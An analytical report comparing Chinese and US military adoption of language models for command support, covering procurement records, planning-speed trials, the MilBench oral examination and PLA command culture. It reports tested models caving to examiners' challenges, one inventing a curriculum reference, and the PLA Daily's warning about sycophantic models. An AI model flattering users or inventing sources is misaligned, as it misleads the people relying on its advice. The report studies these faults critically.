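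TRS, a Beijing software company that Haver also examined, makes a more modest claim. Its 2024 annual report lists the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology as customers for a model that searches and summarises public information. This claim deserves more weight because a listed company risks penalties for false statements in its annual report. However, both customers are academic institutions, and TRS's entire open-source intelligence business brought in only 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) that year.

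### The Baidu story

On 12 January 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, misreported a Chinese military paper, claiming that a PLA laboratory had established a "physical link" between its own military AI and two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 percent in response on Monday 15 January, the next trading day. It was their biggest drop since 2022, and the company lost about HK$36 billion in market value.

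Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined line by line the Chinese journal paper on which the South China Morning Post had based its report. In the paper, researchers at a PLA university proposed an agent that would predict how a battle might develop, which they called a preliminary idea. Their experiments consisted of three questions to commercial chatbots. They gave Baidu's Ernie details of US and Libyan forces before the American air strikes of 1986, asked how the Americans would attack, and then asked how Libya should respond. They also gave iFlytek's Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where each force would go next.

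The newspaper had described a military AI that fed data from sensors and front-line units to the commercial models without human involvement. Pekingnology found no such system in the paper. The researchers had written the questions themselves, and the map matched two maps that were already public. The newspaper later changed its wording to say that the laboratory had "tested" its AI on the models, but did not flag the change until Monday evening, after the shares had fallen.

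Pekingnology's argument is convincing on its main point, and readers can check it against the Chinese passages printed beside the translations. But the claim in its subtitle of "no link with PLA" goes too far, because PLA researchers did put military questions to Baidu's Ernie. They found its predictions too general to help a commander prepare a response. Even a good answer would have proved little, since Ernie may have learned what happened in 1986 from its training data.

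### From paper to routine use

Ranking evidence by how close it comes to showing a command staff using a system helps avoid this kind of mistake. A paper can describe an idea that nobody has built, and a patent does not establish that a design works well. In October 2024, for example, a research academy belonging to the arms company NORINCO applied to patent a method of training the language model ChatGLM on reports from spies, intercepted signals, maps and other sources. The design includes prewritten prompts for officers' jobs, including one that tells the model to develop follow-up plans for possible battlefield outcomes. China granted the patent in May 2025, but Haver did not try to verify the technical claims.

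A tender, or public invitation to bid, shows that a unit wants something enough to start buying it. A contract shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Contracts for military AI in the broad sense are common, and an earlier CSET study found that companies with no declared state ownership had won 764 of them. An exercise shows that troops have tried a system, though the manufacturer's engineers may have been there to help. Routine use is the strongest evidence, because staff usually stop using a tool that wastes their time unless ordered to continue.

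The best evidence from a Chinese exercise concerns NORINCO's Intelligent Precision Strike System. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) reports that the system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and devised strike plans during a PLA exercise. Those are command tasks, but nothing in the description indicates that the system uses a language model. The Decoder reports that PLA personnel already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, but AI other than language models can also do this.

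| Evidence | Chinese finding | US counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | PLA researchers' questions to Ernie and Spark | Staff college trials of agents |
| Patent | NORINCO's intelligence model built on ChatGLM | Not needed, given stronger evidence |
| Tender | Servers for a command system with Qwen and DeepSeek, January 2026 | Request that led to Thunderforge |
| Contract | DeepSeek tools from private companies; training platform from DataExa | Thunderforge contract, March 2025 |
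| Exercise | NORINCO's strike system, with no sign of a language model | Language models in Pacific Sentry, April 2025 |
| Routine use | Claims by DataExa only | Transportation Command's summaries during the war with Iran |

There is solid evidence of Chinese tenders for language models to support military command, less evidence of contracts, and almost none of any later stage. For the United States, there is evidence that at least one headquarters routinely uses language models for this purpose.

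### Why the silence settles little

This comparison reflects what the two countries disclose as well as what they do. In May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to put AI on its classified networks, and researchers in Shanghai were able to quote the announcement in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The US Army also invited reporters to the California desert to watch soldiers use its new command platform in a mock battle, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The PLA doesn't publish anything similar about its headquarters.

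Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that PLA headquarters use language models widely. If they do, secrecy might leave only a 20 percent chance that clear evidence would become public, so finding none should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent. For US forces, the chance of public evidence might be 95 percent, and finding none would lower the same starting estimate to about 5 percent.

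The PLA's public notices are also more likely to reveal experiments than finished systems. Units advertise openly to reach new suppliers, but once a prototype works, they may well secretly buy the version for a wartime headquarters. A unit with its own programmers could also install Qwen on servers it already owns without publishing a notice.

Secrecy also hides failures. If a theater command tried a planning model and its officers ignored it, outsiders would probably never hear of it. But very wide use would be hard to conceal completely, because dozens of headquarters would need servers, repairs and training courses, and some of those purchases would probably appear on the public procurement site. Repeated notices for maintenance or user training at a named command would be better evidence of use than another hundred requests for prototypes.

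## Tests of planning with and without language models

Procurement records do not allow a direct comparison of the two countries, and two published test figures are also hard to compare. A Chinese assistant for battalion commanders reportedly sped up decisions by 43 percent in a simulated landing, while Scale AI advertises that American staffs can plan 36 percent faster with AI agents. The Chinese figure is higher, but the two tests measured different work, and the public accounts of both leave out important details.

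### The Chinese landing test

The assistant comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. A team led by Bo Huang described it in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). It combines language models with incoming battlefield reports to help the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. It filters the reports, points out the main dangers and identifies what the commander still needs to know.

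Armies call these missing facts critical information requirements. In an invented example, a battalion has landed on a beach with two exits. It has received four reports about mines at the western exit and none about the bridge behind the eastern one. A commander busy with the mines may not notice that nobody has looked at the bridge. An assistant that compares the reports with the plan can flag the gap, and the commander can send a drone to check the bridge.

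The university has worked on this problem for years. In *Commander's Critical Information Requirements Generation Method Based on Knowledge Graph*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed drawing up such requirements from a knowledge graph, a database of the connections between things such as a unit, its position and its task. A language model could help by extracting this information from written reports, which someone would otherwise have to do by hand.

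The test involved five military experts who had served for 12 years on average and had experience in amphibious warfare research. CW Pakistan reports that the researchers "pitted" the assistant against these experts, but also that it let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before". Those would be two different experiments. In the first, the assistant competes with the experts. In the second, a team's time with the assistant is compared with its own earlier time, which would be more relevant to command support. But people who run the same landing twice are usually quicker the second time even without new software, so the researchers would have needed some teams to start with the assistant and others without it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* describes the first experiment, in which the system made decisions 43 percent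 faster than experienced commanders.

The two accounts also disagree about the other main result. According to CW Pakistan, the assistant recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy under electronic jamming, which the human commanders could not match. According to The Defense Post, the 90 percent figure was for identifying relevant information. Ninety percent would be poor for recall, since an ordinary database can retrieve everything stored in it. Picking out the relevant reports is much harder, and 90 percent would be impressive if the experts agreed on which reports were relevant. Jamming also does much of its harm by stopping new reports from arriving, and recalling stored data does not replace them.

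The Defense Post credits its figures to the South China Morning Post, which published the story in April as *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. The newspaper's mistaken 2024 story about Baidu was also based on a paper in *Command Control and Simulation*, a journal that belongs to a research institute of the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation, as Pekingnology points out. The 43 percent figure may be sound, but the secondhand accounts are too inconsistent to establish what it measured.

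The only users mentioned in these accounts are people in a simulation, so "deployed" may overstate how far the assistant is in use. CW Pakistan reports that the developers have built it into a command platform "capable of supporting" a battalion's operations, but that phrase describes only what the platform could do. The assistant apparently works with real command software, which is further than most Chinese papers get.

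### American tests of speed

The American figure has a clearer comparison group. According to Newsroom America, teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, and their work was as good or better. Newsroom America identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and does not give the number of teams. The public source for the figure is a Scale AI publication for senior military staff. The company's advertising overstates the result as "Plan 36% Faster", although mission analysis is only one step in planning.

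The number of teams matters because some staffs plan faster than others. Suppose planning times have a standard deviation of 25 percent of the average, so that about two-thirds of teams finish within 25 percent of it. With three teams in each group, a measured time saving of 36 percent would have a margin of error of about 57 percentage points, so the agents might have made no difference. With 20 teams in each group, the margin would shrink to about 16 points, and the true saving would probably be between 20 and 52 percent.

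The Air Force has published more about its own tests, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied software, and American, Canadian and British operators used it in a simulated battle. The operators worked on problems smaller than a campaign plan, such as finding a bomber's route to its target, along with the tankers and jamming it would need, or deciding which base to move aircraft to.

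In this experiment, machines took under a minute and 97 percent of their plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of theirs were. The 97 percent is the score of the best of seven tools, while the human figure describes typical performance. Choosing the best score raises the result even if all seven tools are equally good. If every tool had a true success rate of 85 percent and produced 30 plans, the top score would be about 93 percent on average through luck alone. Luck cannot explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a fair comparison would use a typical tool's score, which Henley does not give.

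Despite the experiment's name, the headline result also compares machines with people, rather than people using machines with people working without them. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The one-minute figure excludes the time needed to finish such drafts. If an operator needed six minutes to check and finish a one-minute draft, the job would take seven minutes instead of 19. That would save 63 percent of the time, a large gain but well short of the 95 percent implied by the headline figures.

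Conditions were easier than in a war. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the team saw no hallucinations, though Ohlund still considered them a risk with language models that had not learned military jargon. It is unclear which of the seven tools used a language model. Conventional software is very good at working out routes and fuel loads, so language models may have contributed little to the 97 percent result.

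The Army is testing COA-GPT, a tool that certainly uses a language model. In an earlier evaluation in the computer game StarCraft II, COA-GPT planned battles better than systems trained by trial and error and came close to expert human players. By July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory was testing it at Fort Irwin in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The move from a game to a field experiment is progress, but StarCraft II scores don't measure how many hours the tool will save a brigade.

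### Tests of military reasoning

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tested language models' thinking with the oral examination that its own students take. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) call this pilot MilBench in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* In February and March 2026, eight examiners on three panels questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 by voice. They chose two or three questions from the students' list of 12 and asked their own follow-up questions. The models had none of the course materials.

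All four models passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.333, an A, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B-plus. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. But no students took the test alongside the models, so the examiners were relying on their memory of past students, and they knew they were grading AI. One examiner, Nagl, was also a co-author of the study. When a panel asked who had shaped US counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq, Claude included Nagl in its answer, though it had not been told he was present. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts, which would remove much of this risk of bias.

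Claude's lead over the other three models is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Boyce and colleagues put the probability that the differences arose by chance at less than one in a thousand. Their calculation treats more than 50 grades as separate measurements, but each examiner gave several grades for the same performance, and those are bound to be similar. A cruder check considers only that Claude came top with all three panels. If the models were equally good and each panel ranked them at random, the same model would come top every time with a probability of one in 16, or about 6 percent. This check ignores the size of Claude's lead, which was more than half a letter grade, so the strength of the evidence probably lies between the two estimates.

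The follow-up questions exposed faults that would matter in a headquarters. All four models backed down when examiners challenged them. Claude agreed immediately when an examiner pointed out a planning error, and Grok did the same when told that its answers were too operational. Examiners are sometimes right, but a staff officer who abandons a correct estimate as soon as a general objects is of little use. ChatGPT described an outdated process for buying equipment as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini's answers got worse after 10 to 15 minutes, but its voice also became garbled, so the voice software may have been part of the problem.

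The examination measures how well a candidate explains strategy, and Boyce and colleagues do not claim that it measures independent decision-making under pressure. It also included no Chinese model, so its results cannot be used to compare the United States with China.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) put the same questions about ten battle scenarios to language models and six military officers. The researchers took the scenarios from a miniature wargaming website and removed names, dates and equipment types. They tested DeepSeek R1 and reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The officers included two newly commissioned lieutenants and two colonels with more than 32 years of service. Models and officers had to assess both sides, predict the winner, explain the causes and revise their reasoning when, for example, supplies failed. The study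 concludes that models can offer valuable support to human planners but that fully autonomous AI command is premature.

Part of the scoring used precision and recall. Precision is the share of a respondent's points that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct points that the respondent found. Suppose eight factors decided a battle. An officer who names five factors and gets four right has a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 50 percent. A model that lists 12 and gets seven right has a precision of 58 percent and a recall of 88 percent. The F1-score, the usual way of combining the two, is 0.62 for the officer and 0.70 for the model. The model scores higher even though five of its 12 points are wrong, and a staff using its list would have to work out which ones.

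The design also favoured the models. The researchers ran every scenario five times on each model and analysed the fifth run because it was the most coherent, whereas the officers apparently answered only once. The researchers attribute the improvement to repetition, but each run took place in a fresh session, so the model should not have been able to learn from earlier runs.

The study compares predictions with what really happened, but some of its battles never took place. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not fight on the North German Plain in 1977, and Soviet forces did not fight NATO-backed paratroopers in 1969. Somebody must have decided the right outcome in those cases. The invented battles also weaken the check that the models were not relying on memory. The models failed to name any battle when the researchers asked, but they could not have recognised the invented ones anyway.

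Ten scenarios are also too few to distinguish DeepSeek from its American rivals unless the gap is very large. A model that picks the winner in eight of ten scenarios could plausibly have a true success rate from 49 to 94 percent.

Another American paper, *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, tested a version of Palantir's AIP, a platform for building AI tools, adapted to draft courses of action for a battalion, the level at which the Chinese assistant also worked. Senior military professionals wrote the test scenarios. The tool produced effective plans for some of them, but its output was inconsistent and it was poor at graphics. Its poor graphics are a serious weakness because a battalion relies on map overlays to show each company where to go. The Chinese assistant has an easier job in this respect because it can help by flagging a missing report, without drawing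 the plan.

### Why 43 and 36 percent cannot be ranked

The table sets the main tests side by side.

| Test | Task | Participants | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | Decisions in a simulated landing | Five experts | Unclear: the experts, or a team's earlier time | 43% faster |
| Test that Scale AI advertises | Mission analysis | Planning teams, number not given | Control groups | 36% faster, with equal or better quality |
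| Third DASH experiment | Options for problems in an air battle | Seven software teams, with operators from three countries | People working by hand | Under a minute against about 19; best tools 97% viable against 48% |
| MilBench | Oral examination in strategy | Four models and eight examiners | Examiners' experience of students | All four passed |
| Ten battle scenarios | Predicting and explaining battles | Three models and six officers | The officers' answers | Useful support, but not ready to command |

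A commander in a landing may have only minutes to decide while reports are still arriving, whereas mission analysis can take hours and ends in a briefing. Even if the tasks were the same, a larger percentage of time saved might only mean that the staff was slower to begin with. If a Chinese staff took 100 minutes without a model and 57 with one, and an American staff took 70 and 45, the Chinese staff would save 43 percent and the American staff 36 percent, but the American staff would be faster both with and without a model.

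The word "faster" is also ambiguous. "43 percent faster" could mean that a 100-minute job takes 43 percent less time, or 57 minutes, or that the staff works at 1.43 times its old speed and finishes in 70 minutes, a saving of only 30 percent. If the Chinese figure refers to speed and the American one to time, the American saving is larger.

Team size can change the measured time savings even more. In the trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students took about five hours to complete mission analysis, while two students with agents took two hours. That cut elapsed time by 60 percent and total hours of work by 94 percent, from about 70 to four. Both figures are higher than any that Scale AI or the Chinese researchers reported, even though the agents' briefing was much weaker than the human one.

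The time saved on one step should also be compared with the time the whole plan takes. For example, a staff might need 40 hours to produce a plan and have two tools that each speed up one step.

| Step | Hours without a tool | Hours with tool A | Hours with tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying information needs | 4 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Mission analysis | 12 | 12 | 7.7 |
| Drafting, testing and comparing options | 16 | 16 | 16 |
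| Writing the order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 38.3 | 35.7 |

Tool A cuts the time needed to identify information needs by 43 percent, and tool B cuts the time needed for mission analysis by 36 percent. Each tool's saving on the whole plan equals its saving on the step multiplied by that step's share of the total time, so A saves 4 percent and B saves 11 percent. Tool A would save more time than B only if identifying information needs took at least 84 percent as long as mission analysis, which here means just over ten hours.

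Checking the tools' output reduces these savings. If officers spend two extra hours verifying tool B's mission analysis, it saves 6 percent of planning time instead of 11. Waiting for information can eliminate the savings. For example, the staff may need a satellite photograph of the far side of the beach before it can choose an option. If the photograph arrives 32 hours into planning, just as a staff without a tool would finish comparing its options, neither tool gets the order out sooner. The battalion leaves at the same time, though the officers may benefit from some extra sleep.

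### A test that would allow a comparison

A proper comparison would give American and Chinese staffs the same problem, set in an invented country so that no model has been trained on accounts of the battle and neither side has to reveal its real plans. The staffs would be equal in size and receive the same messy reports. Planning time would run from the arrival of the reports, so that it included cleaning the data, until an umpire accepted a complete order.

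Each staff should plan two operations, one with a model and one without. Half of the staffs would use the model on the first operation and half on the second, to cancel out practice effects. The staffs would also need to vary which scenario they planned with the model, in case one was easier. Judges from other countries would grade the orders without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used a model. The organisers could then have a human team fight against each plan.

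They should also plant some errors in the reports, such as a tank company counted twice or an outdated load limit for a bridge, and record how many reach the final order. Saving ten hours with a model does not help if the order relies on the wrong load limit. The DASH organisers watched for errors that the tools introduced, and planted errors would show whether a staff also catches mistakes in the reports it receives.

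The test would be more informative if some staffs on each side used their own army's model and others used an open-weight model shared by both sides, such as a version of Qwen. If American staffs gained more than Chinese staffs from the shared model, their advantage would come from training, procedures or familiarity with the software. If they gained more only when each side used its own model, the advantage would come from the models and the tools around them.

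If the saving varied between staffs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the test would need about 128 staffs from each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of seven points, the gap between 43 and 36. Detecting a 20-point difference with the same probability would take only 16 staffs from each country. So even a very well-run test could probably establish only a large lead, and detecting a seven-point lead would hardly be worth the effort.

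Neither government is likely to let its military staffs take part in such a test, but a smaller version is feasible now. Boyce and colleagues have published MilBench's prompt, grading rules and statistical script, so another institution could give the examination to Chinese models, in writing if they lack a suitable voice mode. Retired officers could also plan the same fictional operation with DeepSeek and with an American model. These tests would compare the models but would not show how well a serving PLA staff uses one.

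### What no simulation can show

In a real war, the enemy will study the model too. If American planners use a model that tends to recommend the shorter sea route, an opponent with a similar model can discover this and mine the route. An opponent can also send false radio traffic to mislead the software that summarises it. A human team in an exercise can try such tricks, but only the ones it thinks of, and it has days to learn the model's tendencies, while a real enemy may have years.

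A commander who accepts a model's advice in an exercise might reject it when several hundred soldiers could die, or might cling to it because the decision is unbearable. Exhaustion has similar effects. The five experts in the Chinese test and the operators in Las Vegas worked under time pressure, but they had not been awake for three days and were not under fire.

Real operations have these conditions but no control group. Transportation Command used its summaries during the war with Iran, and analysts can count the late deliveries, but they cannot know how many there would have been without the software. The nearest substitute would be to compare commands that adopted the tools at different times, but analysts would need to allow for the keenest or best-organised headquarters probably adopting them first.

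## What Chinese military writings show about command culture and lack of combat experience

A model's advice can improve a decision only if the commander is allowed to act on it and the staff are allowed to object when it is wrong. The PLA reveals little about how its headquarters work, but it has criticised its own officers in print for decades. Its newspaper now runs more than 2,000 articles a year that mention AI or unmanned systems. The writers all have official approval, so their articles are better evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to believe than of what they do.

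### Party committees and commanders

A PLA unit has two leaders, a commander who directs operations and a political officer, called a commissar in larger units, who looks after loyalty and discipline. They share responsibility for the unit, whereas the US Army places more of it on the individual commander, according to T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command.

Yuhan Lim (2026) explains in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* that a unit's Party standing committee is its highest decision-making body and is responsible for all "major issues". The commissar is usually the committee's secretary, and the commander is its deputy secretary. A commander who wants to change a plan substantially may therefore have to persuade a committee led by someone else.

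Under US doctrine, which the Army calls mission command, a senior commander by contrast states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the method. Suppose a battalion is ordered to seize a bridge to keep enemy tanks from reaching a beach, but finds the bridge already destroyed. An American commander who knows the purpose can block the next crossing without asking anyone, while a Chinese commander may have to wait for approval. A language model could suggest the other crossing to either commander within a minute, but the suggestion is much less useful to a commander who has to wait for approval to act on it.

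In practice, US commanders may not always follow doctrine. The Maven system puts friendly positions on one map, and a US general who can watch a single company may be tempted to direct it.

Western analysts mostly regard the Chinese system as a handicap. Timothy Heath, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thinks its approvals and top-down control give commanders little reason to show initiative, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*. In a 2025 RAND paper, he argues more broadly that armies fight worse when their governments promote officers for loyalty and centralise command to prevent coups. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, expect the two-leader system to cause confusion and slow reactions in combat. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the PLA concentrates on fighting foreign enemies rather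 than on crushing unrest at home, though it has not yet reached its own target for 2027.

Yuhan Lim, a major in Singapore's army, even sees a case for commissars in Western forces, because they could tie operations more closely to political goals. Commissars might also be a useful check when a commander likes a model's plan because it reads well. A commissar who has to agree to the plan may question it, if he or she knows enough about practical matters such as bridges and fuel.

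### The "five incapables"

PLA leaders have summed up their officers' faults in numbered slogans. Blasko (2019) traced these slogans through the Chinese military press in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*. In 2013, Xi revived the "two inabilities", meaning that the PLA was not good enough at fighting a modern war and its officers were not good enough at commanding one. The harshest slogan, the "five incapables" of 2015, is that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

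By early 2019 the slogan "five incapables" had appeared in 163 articles in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The PLA also designed 17 large exercises in 2016 specifically to fix the problem it described.

These complaints are meant partly to make officers train harder, so they are probably exaggerated. They refer only to "some" officers and give no numbers. But Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, argues convincingly that they are not a trick to mislead foreigners, since the PLA publishes most of them only in Chinese and leaves them out of the white papers it writes for readers abroad. The Pentagon's December 2024 report similarly listed commanders' proficiency among the PLA's significant deficiencies, according to DT Next.

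A language model could help with some of the five faults. It can summarise reports for an officer who struggles to judge a situation, list what a superior's order requires during mission analysis, and suggest where to put the troops. The officer must still make the decision, and the model is least dependable in situations nobody has written about. It could therefore make a poor staff fairly competent at routine work but be of little use in a crisis.

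### No major war since 1979

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did rather badly. A soldier who was 20 that year would be 67 in 2026, so almost nobody now serving took part. The air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, according to Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*.

The PLA uses the term "peace disease" for the bad habits that soldiers acquire when they don't expect to fight. Exercises should correct those habits, but many are scripted, predictable or too easy, according to Ma's summary of findings by Jones and colleagues. Chinese studies have called the air force's heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". Officers have a good reason to prefer scripted exercises because one mistake can end a career.

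The PLA is trying to make up for its lack of combat experience. It is expanding its training centres and using dedicated units to play the enemy, according to T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026). It also studies other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA has turned lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into changes in training, purchases and force structure. By watching a war, an army learns which drones work, but its staff officers are less likely to learn how it feels to tell a tired general that the plan has failed.

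### The purge of the high command

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department, on suspicion of violating discipline and the law. Jaehwan Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that their removal left nobody at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. In 2009, Zhang had warned that the gap between the PLA and armies with recent combat experience was growing "day by day".

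The Party expelled both men on 21 September, as Xinhua announced in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The commission had seven members after the 2022 Party congress. Party leaders did not fill its vacancies when they met in late October 2026, which left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

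The vacancies extend further down the hierarchy. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that Xi has begun to fill some of them, and that newly promoted full generals had taken over important commands by August. Erickson (2026) stresses in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon still saw the PLA advancing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges. But Erickson wrote two weeks before the announcement about Zhang Youxia and Liu, and the Pentagon's report was even older.

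For command support, the most important vacancy may be at the Joint Staff Department, which is responsible for operational planning and still had no chief in August. The department would be the natural choice to run a Chinese equivalent of Thunderforge. Someone senior has to decide which data such a system may use and make rival services hand it over, and an acting chief may not want to confront them. The purge could therefore slow adoption, or it could speed it up if ambitious new generals adopt AI to please Xi. There is no public evidence yet of either effect.

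### What 145,000 newspaper articles show

The largest study of how the PLA writes about AI and command, by Jaehwan Lim, covers more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. An earlier review of about 370 articles, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), found great hopes for AI alongside worries about biased data, malfunctions and enemy manipulation. Lim's larger collection makes it possible to follow such themes year by year.

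Jaehwan Lim searched the full text of the articles for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control, which narrowed them to about 57,000. He then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify particular claims. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

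| *PLA Daily* articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to the quality or supply of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Much of the rise from 45 to 153 articles reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. In 2018, about 4.7 percent of the articles that mentioned AI affirmed the commander's authority. At that rate, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025, so the growth in coverage accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Relative to articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same period, the emphasis on the commander's authority rose even less.

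Keyword matching also ignores context, so an article that describes American rules for keeping a "human in the loop", or complains that such rules are too slow, could match the same phrases as one that endorses them. Jaehwan Lim acknowledges this and treats the counts as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, rather than as a close reading of each article. The essay does not report checking a sample by hand, so the size of the error is unknown. An error rate that stayed constant over time would distort the totals more than the trend.

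The newspaper consistently argues that machines can sort data and draft options, but only a person can bear responsibility for a war. Its articles make this case in terms of battle and command more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. That is a little surprising in a Party army, though officers can use professional language to defend their standing against political interference as well as against software.

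An official newspaper can show the position that the PLA has authorised, but not what officers privately think or whether a tired commander reads the model's second option before approving the first. Even if the PLA sincerely requires humans to decide, they could still approve everything the model recommends.

### Plans made by algorithm

Two articles in *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading journal, go further than the newspaper usually does. Dmytro Syzov (2026) summarised them in August for the Ukrainian news site Internetua. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argues that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from that university and the National University of Defense Technology want algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and develop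 plans.

The second article describes ordinary command support. Zhu's proposal is harder to reconcile with *PLA Daily*, which in January 2025 favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). If algorithms produce the best plan, the human only approves it. Zhu may have had fast, narrow decisions in mind, such as which missile to fire at an incoming aircraft, where many armies already accept automation. The articles show that senior officers can argue for more automation in print. However, they are proposals from universities that would receive some of the research money, and they do not describe any working headquarters.

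### Models that flatter the commander

On 9 June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to produce answers that users want to hear, even when they are plainly false. The newspaper called it a "severe threat" to command decisions, intelligence assessment and wargaming, according to Liu (2026), *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

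The fault comes partly from training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. People tend to like being agreed with, so the adjustment rewards agreement as well as accuracy. The model can also favor agreement during a conversation, as the user's questions reveal which answer would be welcome.

Suppose 60 percent of a commander's favourite plans are sound. A frank staff approves 80 percent of the sound plans and 30 percent of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound to 80 percent. A flattering model approves 95 percent of the sound plans and 90 percent of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 61 percent. The commander learns almost nothing from the model's approval but probably feels much better about the plan.

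American models have the same fault. In the Army War College's oral examination, all four models backed down when examiners challenged them. The comparison therefore depends on whether someone present will say that the model is only agreeing with the general. The newspaper's warning is a good sign because it shows that PLA writers understand the danger and are allowed to discuss it publicly. But the warning attributes the problem to algorithms and users' biases, which are safer to criticize than generals who punish disagreement.

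### Would weak officers make the PLA a keener user?

Inexperience and central control might help the PLA adopt these tools. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) argues that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and may use AI to stand in for a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". Leaders who doubt their officers' judgment have reason to want a second opinion from a machine, and central control lets them order everyone to use one.

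The distrust is well documented in the slogans and in Xi's purges, although the official grounds for the purges are discipline and corruption rather than bad generalship. There is also good evidence that the PLA wants machine advice. It has asked companies for decision-support systems, and in July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that after the American campaign in Iran, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to integrate AI faster.

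The link between the PLA's command weaknesses and its interest in AI is mostly inference. The United States has far more experienced officers and wants very similar planning tools, so the PLA's requests do not prove that it is trying to replace weak commanders. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 Chinese military articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It lists remedying commanders' shortcomings as one of the uses of AI to watch for in future. It found conceptual discussion, but no concrete applications, of using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The National Bureau of Asian Research likewise suggests that PLA leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get round disloyal officers if corruption at the top continues.

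Jaehwan Lim objects that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to the idea of replacing commanders with computers. This is a fair point about what the institution will endorse, but it is weak evidence about Xi's intentions. Officers read the newspaper every day, so it would be unlikely to report that the leadership thinks a computer would do their jobs better, even if that were true.

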